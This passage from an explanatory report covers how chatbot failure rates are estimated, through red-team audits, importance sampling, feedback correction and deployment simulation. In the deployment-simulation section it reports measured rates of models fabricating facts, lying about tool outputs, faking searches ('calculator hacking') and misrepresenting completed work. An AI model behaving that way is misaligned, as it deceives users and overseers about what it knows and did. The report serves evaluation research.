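The results are less certain than they would be with 330 independent responses, because the 11 chatbots answered 30 prompts about only 10 claims. If the responses were independent, a rate of 28% would have a standard error of about 2.5 points. But several chatbots may repeat the same claim because they find the same unreliable websites. If all the responses to each claim were the same, the standard error would be 14 points. The true standard error is probably between the two.

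Changes over time can also reflect how often models decline to answer. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of responses in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. Among the prompts they did answer, the rate rose much less, from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%. Because they had stopped declining, chatbots also gave more good answers, and the share of all responses that answered without repeating the claim rose from 51% to 65%.

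NewsGuard also worked with the broadcaster NPR on *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test of 15 false narratives spread by Russia, China and Iran. Researchers wrote a neutral and a leading question about each narrative and put all 30 questions to six chatbots, which debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. Google objected that such questions are "rare" and not representative of normal use, which is a fair reason not to treat the remaining quarter as a general error rate.

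The rarity of the questions matters less for NPR's main comparison, because NPR put the same questions to chatbots and search engines, so rarity can't by itself explain the difference between them. Chatbots left the false narratives unchallenged less often than traditional search results did, while the AI summaries above search results did so more often. However, NPR had to define failure differently for a page of links, and not every search produced an AI summary. Microsoft's Bing showed one for fewer than half the questions, so its summary results cover a smaller set that its own software selected.

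Publishing an audit can also make its questions less reliable for later tests. After NPR shared the failed searches with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had already updated some of its responses. Repeating the same searches would probably exaggerate how much the products had improved.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) also started from fake content and false claims already circulating online. Several models gave it misinformation, both before and after it published its own articles on the claims. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit that instead asked six chatbots about emerging news. Its questions were closer to what a news reader might ask, but the audit found that accuracy was fragile when prompts were imperfect, so auditors who start from real news still need to know how people word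 their questions.

### Importance sampling

A search can produce a rate if the evaluator knows exactly how much it favored failures. In importance sampling, the evaluator draws cases from a distribution q that is tilted toward failure, instead of the real distribution p. Each case then gets a weight of p/q, which is inverse-probability weighting in another form. If h(x) is 1 when case x is a failure and 0 when it isn't, the estimate from k draws is

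estimated failure rate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Suppose failing cases make up one in 10,000 of the real distribution and half of the tilted one, and the tilt makes each of them more likely by the same factor. Each failing case then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. A thousand draws from the tilted distribution will contain about 500 failures, so the estimated failure rate will be about 500 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or one in 10,000. A thousand draws from the real distribution would usually contain no failures.

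Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tilted the distribution of inputs. They estimated how often three very small language models would produce a particular word or piece of a word as their next output. The true probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and Wu and Hilton measured them by running each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs. They scored the estimates with

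loss = t/e − ln(t/e) − 1

where t is the true probability and e is the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. Importance sampling had the lowest average loss.

Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an importance sampling method if the weights can be calculated, which is difficult in practice. They knew the probability of each input because their inputs were strings of words drawn independently from simple distributions. But nobody has a formula for the probability that a user will type a given question, and a human red-teamer can't state the probability of having thought of a prompt.

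Importance sampling also depends on finding failures. For the rarest outputs it often finds none, so its estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton's loss is infinite when an estimate is zero, so they adjusted all the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that an auditor would not have the true probabilities needed to fit such a curve.

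Wu and Hilton also tried a method that needs no examples of failure. It records a model's internal activity on random inputs, splits each record into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the rare output. The method did worse than importance sampling but better than ordinary random sampling. It assumes that the two parts are independent, and Parulekar and Liu found that when they aren't, it mostly overestimates the probability of rare events.

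Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps and multiplies the estimated probabilities of each step. If one case in 10 passes the first threshold, one in 10 of those passes the next, and so on through six thresholds, the event has a probability of one in a million. When they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method beat the recombination method on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, the recombination method could do better because it tended to overestimate. Their method relies on an approximate model of the internal activity, so a poor approximation would bias the result.

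Angell and colleagues avoided the problem of unknown input probabilities by fixing the prompt and sampling answers from a different distribution. A language model assigns a probability to every answer it could give, so anyone with access to its internals can calculate p exactly. For q, they used an altered version of the same model that misbehaved more often. On the 313 harmful requests, 1,000 weighted answers generally gave about the same rates as 10,000 ordinary ones. The method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. They also applied it to hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), with 20 leading questions for each. The method was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, with the largest gains where failures were rarest. For the comparison on harmful requests, they excluded requests that produced no failures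 in 10,000 ordinary answers, so it didn't test the method on the rarest cases.

The estimate can be far off if the altered model fails in different ways from the original. Suppose the original model fails in two ways, each once in 20,000 answers. The altered model fails in the first way often but in the second only once in a million answers. A sample of 1,000 answers will almost always miss the second kind of failure, so the estimated total will be half the true value. About one sample in 1,000 will include the second kind, with a weight of 50, and that single answer will raise the estimate above 5%. The estimates are still correct on average over all possible samples, but an auditor who takes only one sample will probably get an estimate that looks precise and is too low.

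A good estimate for one prompt may not apply to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had a model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them better at drawing out harmful answers. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case, Phi-4's estimated probability rose from about one in a million to 19%. Estimating an overall rate therefore requires a representative set of prompts, and Angell and colleagues say a model of ordinary users' prompts would be an extremely valuable next step.

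Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, aims for a lower bound on the rate instead. On 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, it describes training models to write realistic prompts that bring out a chosen behavior, and using a "propensity bound" as a lower limit on how often and how strongly the behavior occurs. One general way to get such a bound is to average the logarithms of the importance weights, because the average of the logs is never more than the log of the average. Suppose every prompt in a search produces the behavior, half with a weight of one in 10,000 and half with a weight of one in 100 million. The ordinary weighted estimate is about one in 20,000, while the bound is one in a million. Such a bound avoids overstating the rate, but it may be low only because the search was poor. It also depends on what counts as a realistic prompt. In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*,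 a Transluce speaker says evaluators also need to know how likely the failing contexts are in real use, and suggests measuring this with user data or simulated users.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

An evaluator with a small random sample of queries can try to predict the worst behavior in a much larger one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, do this with extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that hydrologists use to predict rare floods from ordinary river records. They first estimate each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. They convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

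ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

To predict the elicitation probability of the worst of n queries, they use the line to find the score that one query in n should exceed, then convert that score back to a probability. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, so the predicted probability is 10⁻² for the worst in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000.

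Jones and colleagues tested this on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability of a specific harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The predictions were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. The new method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, and the simpler one 72%.

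They also predicted the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries gets a single answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This is the best-of-n formula with a different probability for each query. With samples of 1,000, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method. That may be accurate enough to warn a developer that a failure is likely, but not to compare two models whose rates differ by a factor of two.

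The method assumes that the evaluation queries come from the same distribution as users' queries. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from the same generated set, and they didn't test what happens when the two differ. A red-teamer can't use the method to correct a biased search, because a line fitted to prompts chosen because they succeeded would predict the results of more searching by the same person. The linear fit may also fail at larger scales, since the larger sets in the main test were at most 900 times the size of the samples, while a popular chatbot answers billions of queries.

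### When the worst case is the right target

Red-teamers can reply that they were never trying to estimate an average. Wu and Hilton note that some failures would be so catastrophic that even one is unacceptable, and that a failure too rare to appear in training can become common when an adversary chooses the inputs. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* similarly defends the company's leading and malicious prompts, calling their tendency to provoke falsehoods "a feature, not a bug". Some users do want to confirm what they already believe, and propagandists use chatbots to produce false claims in bulk.

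This reply is right about determined adversaries. If an attacker can make 100 attempts and needs only one success, 63% is the correct measure of risk for a model that fails 1% of the time. The figure is wrong only when it is presented as the error rate for an ordinary user, who asks once.

Frequency still matters for many other decisions, such as which of two failures a developer should fix first. Jones and colleagues add that a search optimized to find failures can find some that are too rare ever to occur in practice and miss others because they lie outside the area searched. The worst failure found is therefore only a lower limit on how badly the model can behave. If two teams search two models with different amounts of skill and effort, their results don't show which model's worst possible failure is more severe.

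Red-team searches that find nothing are even harder to interpret, because their attempts aren't a random sample of users' conversations. If an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen conversations and finds no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1%, because a higher rate would produce no failures less than 5% of the time. The same calculation can't be applied to 300 red-team attempts that find nothing.

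## User feedback and conversations flagged for errors

People who use a chatbot affect the evidence about it by choosing what to ask and which answers to rate or report. Their choice of questions doesn't bias an estimate of how often the chatbot misleads its users, because the questions they ask are the target population. If a third of those questions are about spreadsheets, a third of the sample should be too. Even if people stop asking about subjects the chatbot has handled badly, the resulting error rate is still correct for what they now ask.

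User ratings and reports distort estimates of how honest and calibrated a model is. Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but users usually rate only 0.5 to 5% of answers, according to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026). People who click are often delighted or, more often, annoyed, so whether an answer gets rated depends on how the user felt about it, which is called outcome-dependent selection.

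### Working back from thumbs to quality

Morandi and Viswanathan tried to estimate the share of all answers that users would find satisfactory, without anyone checking the answers. Their software sorts conversations into topics by meaning and counts the thumbs-up and thumbs-down in each. Let n be the number of conversations on a topic, q the share with a satisfactory answer, r₊ the chance that a satisfied user leaves a rating and r₋ the chance that a dissatisfied one does. The expected counts are

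thumbs-up = n × q × r₊

thumbs-down = n × (1 − q) × r₋

The selection ratio is r₋/r₊, where r₋ and r₊ are the shares of dissatisfied and satisfied users who leave a rating. Counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down can't determine it, because there are two counts and three unknowns: r₋, r₊ and the share of answers that were satisfactory. For example, a topic might have 1,000 conversations, 40 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. If everyone is equally likely to leave a rating, 40% of the answers were satisfactory and 10% of users rated them. But the counts fit equally well if 80% were satisfactory, 5% of satisfied users left a rating and 30% of dissatisfied users did. More conversations wouldn't help, because both explanations predict the same proportions.

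Morandi and Viswanathan get around this by adding outside assumptions about how people use the buttons. They express these as Bayesian priors, which are ranges of plausible values set before the model is fitted to the data. Their priors put r₊ at around 7% and the selection ratio at around 2.5, with room for both to vary. In the example, a response rate of 7% would mean that 40 / 70, or 57%, of the answers were satisfactory. A selection ratio of 2.5 would raise the odds from 40:60 to 100:60, which is 62.5%. The model's estimate has to fit the counts and both priors reasonably well, so for this topic it would be close to these two figures.

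The model is hierarchical. Each topic has its own quality and response rates, but the model also uses data from the other topics to estimate them, so a topic with only a few ratings gets an estimate close to the average of the others. The method then averages the topics' estimates, weighting each by its share of all conversations instead of its share of ratings.

### How well the correction worked

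To test the method, Morandi and Viswanathan needed data in which they knew the quality of every answer. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored language models' answers from 1 to 10, and counted scores of 7 or more as satisfactory. They simulated users who rated only some of the answers. Satisfied users responded 2% to 12% of the time, depending on the topic, and dissatisfied users were up to 10 times as likely to respond. The true share of satisfactory answers was 62.5%.

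| Method | Estimated quality | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the ratings | 26.2% | none given |
| Topics reweighted by their share of conversations | 37.9% | none given |
| Hierarchical model, all users on a topic equally likely to respond | 36.4% | 33.1–39.5% |
| Hierarchical model, one pair of response rates for all topics | 84.7% | 83.2–86.0% |
| Hierarchical model, separate rates for each topic, weak priors | 30.0% | 14.0–52.7% |
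| Hierarchical model, separate rates for each topic, informative priors | 54.8% | 37.6–72.0% |

Reweighting topics removed less than a third of the bias, because dissatisfied users were still overrepresented within each topic. Only the model with informative priors produced an interval that contained the true value. When Morandi and Viswanathan repeated the simulation 50 times, that model's interval contained the true value every time but was typically 40 points wide. An operator could learn from such an estimate that the raw ratings are far too low, but not whether an update had improved the chatbot by 5 points.

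An auditor cannot choose the right correction by checking which statistical model fits the ratings best. The model that assumed equal response rates predicted the observed counts almost as well as the one with informative priors, but its estimate was off by 26 points, compared with 8 for the other model.

The test was also easier for the method than a real product might be. Satisfied users' simulated response rates were spread uniformly from 2% to 12%, so they averaged 7%, exactly where the prior was centered. The prior for the selection ratio, at 2.5, was also close to the typical simulated value of about 3.2. When simulated users were no more likely to complain than to praise, the plain average was off by 2.5 points and the corrected estimate by 12.5. The software also failed to assign 49% of the conversations to a topic and dropped them, so a real estimate made this way would leave out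 many unusual questions.

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that operators of real products derive the priors from their own counts by assuming, as a starting point, that about half of the answers are satisfactory. If 5% of conversations get a thumbs-up and 10% a thumbs-down, this gives a response rate of 10% for satisfied users and a selection ratio of 2. But putting those two numbers back into the equations gives a quality of 50%, whatever the counts. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that this isn't circular because the priors are wide enough to cover any plausible level of quality, and they consider 30 to 70% a generous range for a commercial product. Wide priors do make the interval reflect the uncertainty better, but they still pull the estimate toward 50%. This would matter little for the simulated system, whose quality is 62.5%, but a great deal for one at 90%.

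### The production case

In the paper's most striking example, the ratings of a deployed product implied that 34% of its answers were good, while its "recovered true quality" was 83%, which is outside the range that Morandi and Viswanathan call generous. The figures come from Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*, a defensive publication, which inventors release so that nobody else can patent their idea. Morandi is an author of both works. Morandi and Viswanathan say that the earlier work had no public, reproducible validation. They report neither the number of conversations nor an independent check of the answers, so the 83% seems to be the output of a correction, not a measurement that could be used to test one.

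They also identify the earlier publication's method as the one that assumes all users on a topic are equally likely to respond. In the 50 simulations, that method's interval never contained the true value. If it produced the 83%, the whole increase from 34% must have come from reweighting topics. That is possible because some types of conversation in the deployment were reportedly more than 28 times as likely to attract feedback as others. The types that attracted more feedback may have been the ones the system handled worst.

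A single selection ratio would have to be about 9.5 to explain the increase. Morandi and Viswanathan say that negative feedback is typically 1.5 to 6 times as likely as positive, and ratios in that range would raise 34% to between 44% and 76%. The case makes it plausible that raw ratings can be far too pessimistic, but it doesn't establish a gap of 49 points.

### Testing new models on old complaints

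OpenAI tests new models on ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models flagged a factual error. It removes identifying details, has the new models respond, and uses an automated grader to check the responses for errors. The company reports the results in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in October, still included the test.

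OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on flagged conversations should be much higher than in ordinary use. Using these conversations to compare models can also be misleading. If users' flags were correct, every original answer was wrong, but some of those errors were due to chance. If the old model answered the same questions again, it might be wrong only 40% of the time. An equally accurate new model would also be wrong 40% of the time, so comparing its answers with the original ones would show the error rate falling from 100% to 40%, purely through regression to the mean.

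The remedy is to have the old model answer the same prompts again, so that neither model is judged on answers selected for their errors. OpenAI appears to do this, though it doesn't say so outright in its descriptions of the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) notes that its figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models, which implies that OpenAI ran them again. It also reports that GPT-5.5's responses contained an error only 3% less often than GPT-5.4's. If GPT-5.5 had been compared with the original flagged answers, nearly all of which were presumably wrong, about 97% of its own responses would have had to contain an error.

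A test whose questions come from one model's failures is biased against that model, as TruthfulQA is against GPT-3, and regenerating the answers doesn't remove the bias. OpenAI recognizes this problem elsewhere in the GPT-6 Astra card, where it says earlier models' worse results on a fixed set of adversarial prompts are expected because attackers designed the prompts to defeat those models. A fairer test of factual errors would include as many complaints about the new model as about the old one, but nobody can collect complaints about the new model before its release.

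When models are tested on conversations that users flagged for errors, the effect of selection depends partly on the measure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports both whether a response contains any factual error and whether it repeats the specific error that a user flagged. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 but was significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones. A new model could avoid the flagged errors just by making different ones, so the overall error rate is better evidence that it is more truthful. Selection may not explain the difference between the two results, though, because OpenAI says only that the conversations came from users of "prior models". If most of the complaints were about models older than GPT-5.5, selection would have put GPT-5.5 at little or no disadvantage.

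GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and repeated fewer of the flagged ones. The improvement was greatest when the models had very little time to reason, so its size depends on reasoning time as well as the questions.

The unit of measurement can also change the result. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5's individual claims were "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's. The improvement per response was only the 3% because GPT-5.5 made more claims in each response. For example, if the old model makes 10 claims per response and each has a 5% chance of being false, about 40% of its responses will contain an error. If the new model cuts the error rate per claim by 23% but makes 12 or 13 claims per response, about 39% of its responses will still contain one.

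### Flagged conversations beside ordinary ones

OpenAI has also tested models on prompts that nobody chose for an earlier failure. According to Aigazine's account of the system card for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* introduced in December 2025, the company used thousands of prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations:

| Model | Claims that were false | Responses with at least one major error |
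|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The answers that users flagged would have an error rate near 100% because they were selected for containing errors, so treating them as typical would overstate the rate per response by a factor of more than ten. Using new answers to the same questions would reduce that factor. In the table, the rate per response is six or seven times the rate per claim even when the prompts and models are identical, so a comparison has to use the same unit.

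OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for the versions of GPT-5.6 released in August, provides the best evidence for comparing flagged and less selected prompts with the same models and grader. It compares these versions with GPT-5.5 Instant on the flagged conversations, on conversations representative of factuality-heavy ChatGPT use, and on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. For its safety tests, OpenAI ran its models at the lowest reasoning settings it offers, to reflect the vast majority of use. GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were about 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's were about 30% lower on the flagged and factuality-heavy conversations, and more than 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial prompts.

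For both models, the reductions were about the same on the flagged conversations as on the factuality-heavy ones. They should have been larger on the flagged conversations if selecting for older models' mistakes had greatly exaggerated the improvement. Claimer's *Public evidence library* records similar evidence from an earlier comparison, in which OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on flagged conversations and 52.5% fewer on high-stakes prompts. Flagged conversations therefore seem to reflect relative improvement reasonably well, at least for these models. A test that used only fresh complaints about the immediately preceding model could be less fair.

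Relative improvements carry over to ordinary use much better than absolute ones. A 60% reduction would lower an error rate of 50% by 30 points, but a rate of 5.8% by only 3.5 points. Even the factuality-heavy set isn't a random sample of what people ask. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), which defines the same three sets, states that none of the results reflect how common errors are in production, because all three concentrate on situations where errors are likely.

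Results on ordinary conversations have been more mixed. In a test it calls deployment simulation, OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 answer a broadly representative set of past ChatGPT conversations, and it found signs that GPT-5.5 fabricated facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false alarms, perhaps more for one model than the other. The test also counted "fabricated facts" as a type of deception and didn't count all factual errors, so the result doesn't directly contradict the improvement on flagged conversations. But it shows that a model can improve on past complaints without clearly improving on every related measure in ordinary use.

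### Errors that nobody notices

All of these methods start from a user's reaction, so they miss errors that users don't recognize. Al-Sibai's *GPT-5 Is Making Huge Factual Errors, Users Say* quotes a ChatGPT user who wondered how often they had accepted false information without checking it. Neither that user nor anyone who sees only the complaints can tell how often this happens.

Weighting complaints by the inverse of their inclusion probability doesn't correct for errors that users never notice. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 false answers, of which users notice 400 and report 20. If an auditor knows that users report 5% of the errors they notice, each complaint counts as 20 errors and the estimate is 400. The other 600 errors had no chance of being reported, so the weighting can't account for them.

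Unnoticed errors also cause problems for corrections based on thumbs, because a user who believes a false answer may give it a thumbs-up. In Morandi and Viswanathan's simulation, every thumbs-up went to a satisfactory answer and every thumbs-down to an unsatisfactory one. In practice, a chatbot might answer 1,000 questions and get 200 wrong, while its users notice only 80 of the errors. If they are satisfied with the other 920 answers and give 5% of them a thumbs-up, the chatbot receives 46 thumbs-up. If they give a thumbs-down to 25% of the 80 errors they notice, it receives 20 thumbs-down.

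The plain average of these ratings is 46 / 66, or 70%, which is 10 points below the chatbot's true accuracy of 80%. An auditor who knows the selection ratio is 5 will multiply the odds by 5 and get 92%. That is the correct share of satisfied users, but it overestimates truthfulness by 12 points, so the correction makes the error larger.

Comparisons between models can also go wrong because users may notice a larger share of one model's errors than another's. If two models are each wrong 10% of the time but users notice 40% of one model's errors and 20% of the other's, the second will receive half as many complaints. Users might notice fewer of its errors because it writes more persuasively, or because it attracts users who know less about what they ask. A developer who judged progress by complaints could reward a model for making its errors harder to spot.

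Finding errors that users miss requires checking answers that nobody has complained about. An automated grader with web access, like the one OpenAI uses, can catch some of these errors. But when it is run on flagged conversations, it checks only those in which a user has already noticed something wrong.

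## Replaying real conversations to compare selected and representative samples

A developer can find out how a model behaves in ordinary use by drawing past conversations at random, having a new model answer them and grading every answer, including the ones no user questioned. OpenAI does this before releasing a model, in its deployment simulations. It also keeps a set of prompts collected because earlier models had misbehaved on them, so its figures allow a direct comparison between selected prompts and a representative sample.

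### How deployment simulation works

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues start with recent conversations between users and a released model. They pick user messages uniformly at random and keep each conversation through that message. The candidate model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches the new replies for untracked kinds of misbehavior, and graders (language models with fixed instructions) label each reply for known kinds. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast for that behavior. After the release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, which shows how accurate the forecast was.

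Every eligible message is equally likely to be sampled, so the forecast needs no weights, but eligible messages are only part of what people send to ChatGPT. Williams and colleagues used conversations with OpenAI's "Thinking" models from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. If people who withhold their data ask about more sensitive subjects, the forecasts won't show how the model handles those subjects.

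The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the production results, though they had improved the method and revised the forecasts after the model's release. They also made retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Across the three models, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI puts the median error at a factor of 1.5, such as forecasting 15 or 6.7 cases per 100,000 when the true number is 10.

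### Forecasts of dishonest behavior

Seven of the 20 categories concern honesty. The table shows rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual, GPT-5.4 | Actual, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127 | 322 | 268 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 339 | 247 | 244 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 281 | 259 | 256 |
| Lying about tools | 198 | 207 | 65 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 15.4 | 34.5 | 49.0 |
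| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 12.1 | 8.3 | 16.0 |

The clearest success was the forecast for lying about tools, which means misstating or inventing what a tool returned. The rate more than tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the forecast was within 5% of the GPT-5.4 rate. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This was 21 times as common as forecast. For five of the seven behaviors, assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate than the forecast.

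The graders count a fabricated fact only when a model presents something as true although its written reasoning indicates that it isn't. GPT-5.4 did this in about one reply in 310. Sincere mistakes don't count, so the figure measures honesty rather than truthfulness, and none of these figures is an error rate.

The figures also depend on the graders. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI acknowledges that a larger share of the replies flagged by its grader for fabricated facts are false alarms than with other graders. False alarms can greatly inflate the measured rate of a rare behavior. A grader that wrongly flagged one in 1,000 honest replies would add about 100 cases per 100,000 replies. The forecast and the observed rate both rely on the same grader, so they could agree closely and both be wrong.

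Williams and colleagues had registered a hypothesis that simulation would beat the assumption of no change. They scored each forecast with

score = −[K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)] / N

where p is the forecast rate and K is the number of replies, out of N, that showed the behavior. A lower score means that the forecast made the actual count less surprising. Simulation had the lower score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly higher. The p-value was 0.66, so the data didn't support the hypothesis.

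This result depended largely on the honesty categories. Simulation lost about as much on fabricated facts as it gained on lying about tools, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit. An earlier version of the analysis was more favorable to simulation (p = 0.20), partly because a transcription error put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 268. Simulation was more useful when behavior changed substantially. It had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the other nine.

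Errors can arise because users' questions have changed since the conversations were sampled, or because the replay differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment again. A perfect replay would have reproduced the production rates, but this one did not, and the mismatch explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The change in users' questions between two releases thus caused less error than faults in the replay, which the researchers think arose mainly because the replies were generated with different software from the live product's. They warn that the result may not hold if a new model can do something quite new.

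Comparing one simulation with another should cancel some of these faults. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 Sol by replaying conversations from the same source with that model and with GPT-5.5. It forecast that concealed uncertainty would fall by 10% and misrepresented work by about 30%. However, it counted any change with a p-value below 0.1 as significant and didn't correct for testing many categories, so some of the changes could be due to chance. It also couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the simulation too much.

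### How far selected prompts overstate production rates

OpenAI's regular safety test, Challenging Prompts, uses prompts from real conversations that had led models to misbehave. It resembles the company's test on conversations flagged for factual errors but covers disallowed content, such as hate and harassment, rather than honesty. So its results show how strong this kind of selection can be, but they don't provide a correction for any honesty score.

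Williams and colleagues report GPT-5.4's failure rates on these prompts and in production. Dividing the first by the second gives an overstatement factor:

| Category | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Failures per 100,000 production replies | Overstatement factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 351 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 276 |
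| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 182 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 146 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

The factors differ so much that ranking categories by the selected prompts gives the wrong order of priorities. Violence has the second-highest failure rate on Challenging Prompts but only the fifth-highest in production, where sexual content comes first. In the last two categories, selection made GPT-5.4 look better than it was, since it handled every selected prompt acceptably but still failed in real conversations. This can happen when a developer fixes the failures it has collected while others remain, or when a small set of prompts produces no failures by luck.

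Selection may not explain the whole gap. OpenAI runs this test without the safeguards used with a released model, such as classifiers that block unsafe answers. If those safeguards prevented some failures in production, they account for part of each factor.

The factor also changes from one model to the next, so no single constant can correct the scores, even within one category. For hate, the factor was about 1,026 for GPT-5, 418 for GPT-5.1, 118 for GPT-5.2 and 146 for GPT-5.4. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the failure rate on the selected prompts fell from 15.9% to 2.1%, while the production rate fell only from 38.0 to 17.8 per 100,000. An auditor who divided GPT-5.2's score by GPT-5.1's factor would have estimated about 5 failures per 100,000, less than a third of the actual rate.

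### Correcting the scores with data from earlier models

Williams and colleagues tried a more flexible correction. For each category, they fitted a straight line to the results of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 on logarithmic scales:

ln(production rate) = α × ln(failure rate on Challenging Prompts) + β

If α were 1, this would mean dividing every score by the same factor. With other values of α, the factor can change with the score. They then put GPT-5.4's score into the equation to estimate its production rate.

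Fitting the line to the published figures for hate gives an α of about 0.16, so a tenfold increase in the score would raise the estimated production rate by only about 45%. The corrected estimate therefore depends little on the score and stays close to the average of past production rates. For GPT-5.4, the correction gave an estimate of 18.6 per 100,000 and simulation gave 25.1, while the actual rate was 39.0.

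For sexual content, α is about −0.96. Among the three earlier models, those that failed more often on the selected prompts failed less often in production. Because GPT-5.4 did worse on the prompts than GPT-5.2, the correction predicted that it would do better in production. The corrected estimate was 53.9 failures per 100,000, compared with 92.1 from simulation and an actual rate of 110.2. With only three earlier models, one unusual result can reverse the sign of the slope.

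Simulation scored better in six of the nine categories. Williams and colleagues had also registered this comparison as a hypothesis, and the final p-value was 0.047. However, they don't treat the result as confirmatory, because they found and corrected a mistake in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the production results. The correction made those estimates more accurate, which weakened the case for simulation and raised the p-value from 0.006.

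A developer may care more about whether a problem will get better or worse than about its exact rate. Among 13 cases in which the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). But three of the six Challenging Prompts misses were for extremism, where no model failed on any selected prompt, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, simulation was right in nine of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. The evidence favors the representative sample, but by less than the gap between 92% and 54% suggests.

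Like any random sample, a simulation misses very rare failures, and OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could use a form of importance sampling, which would oversample conversations where failures are likely and then correct for the oversampling.

### A public substitute for private conversations

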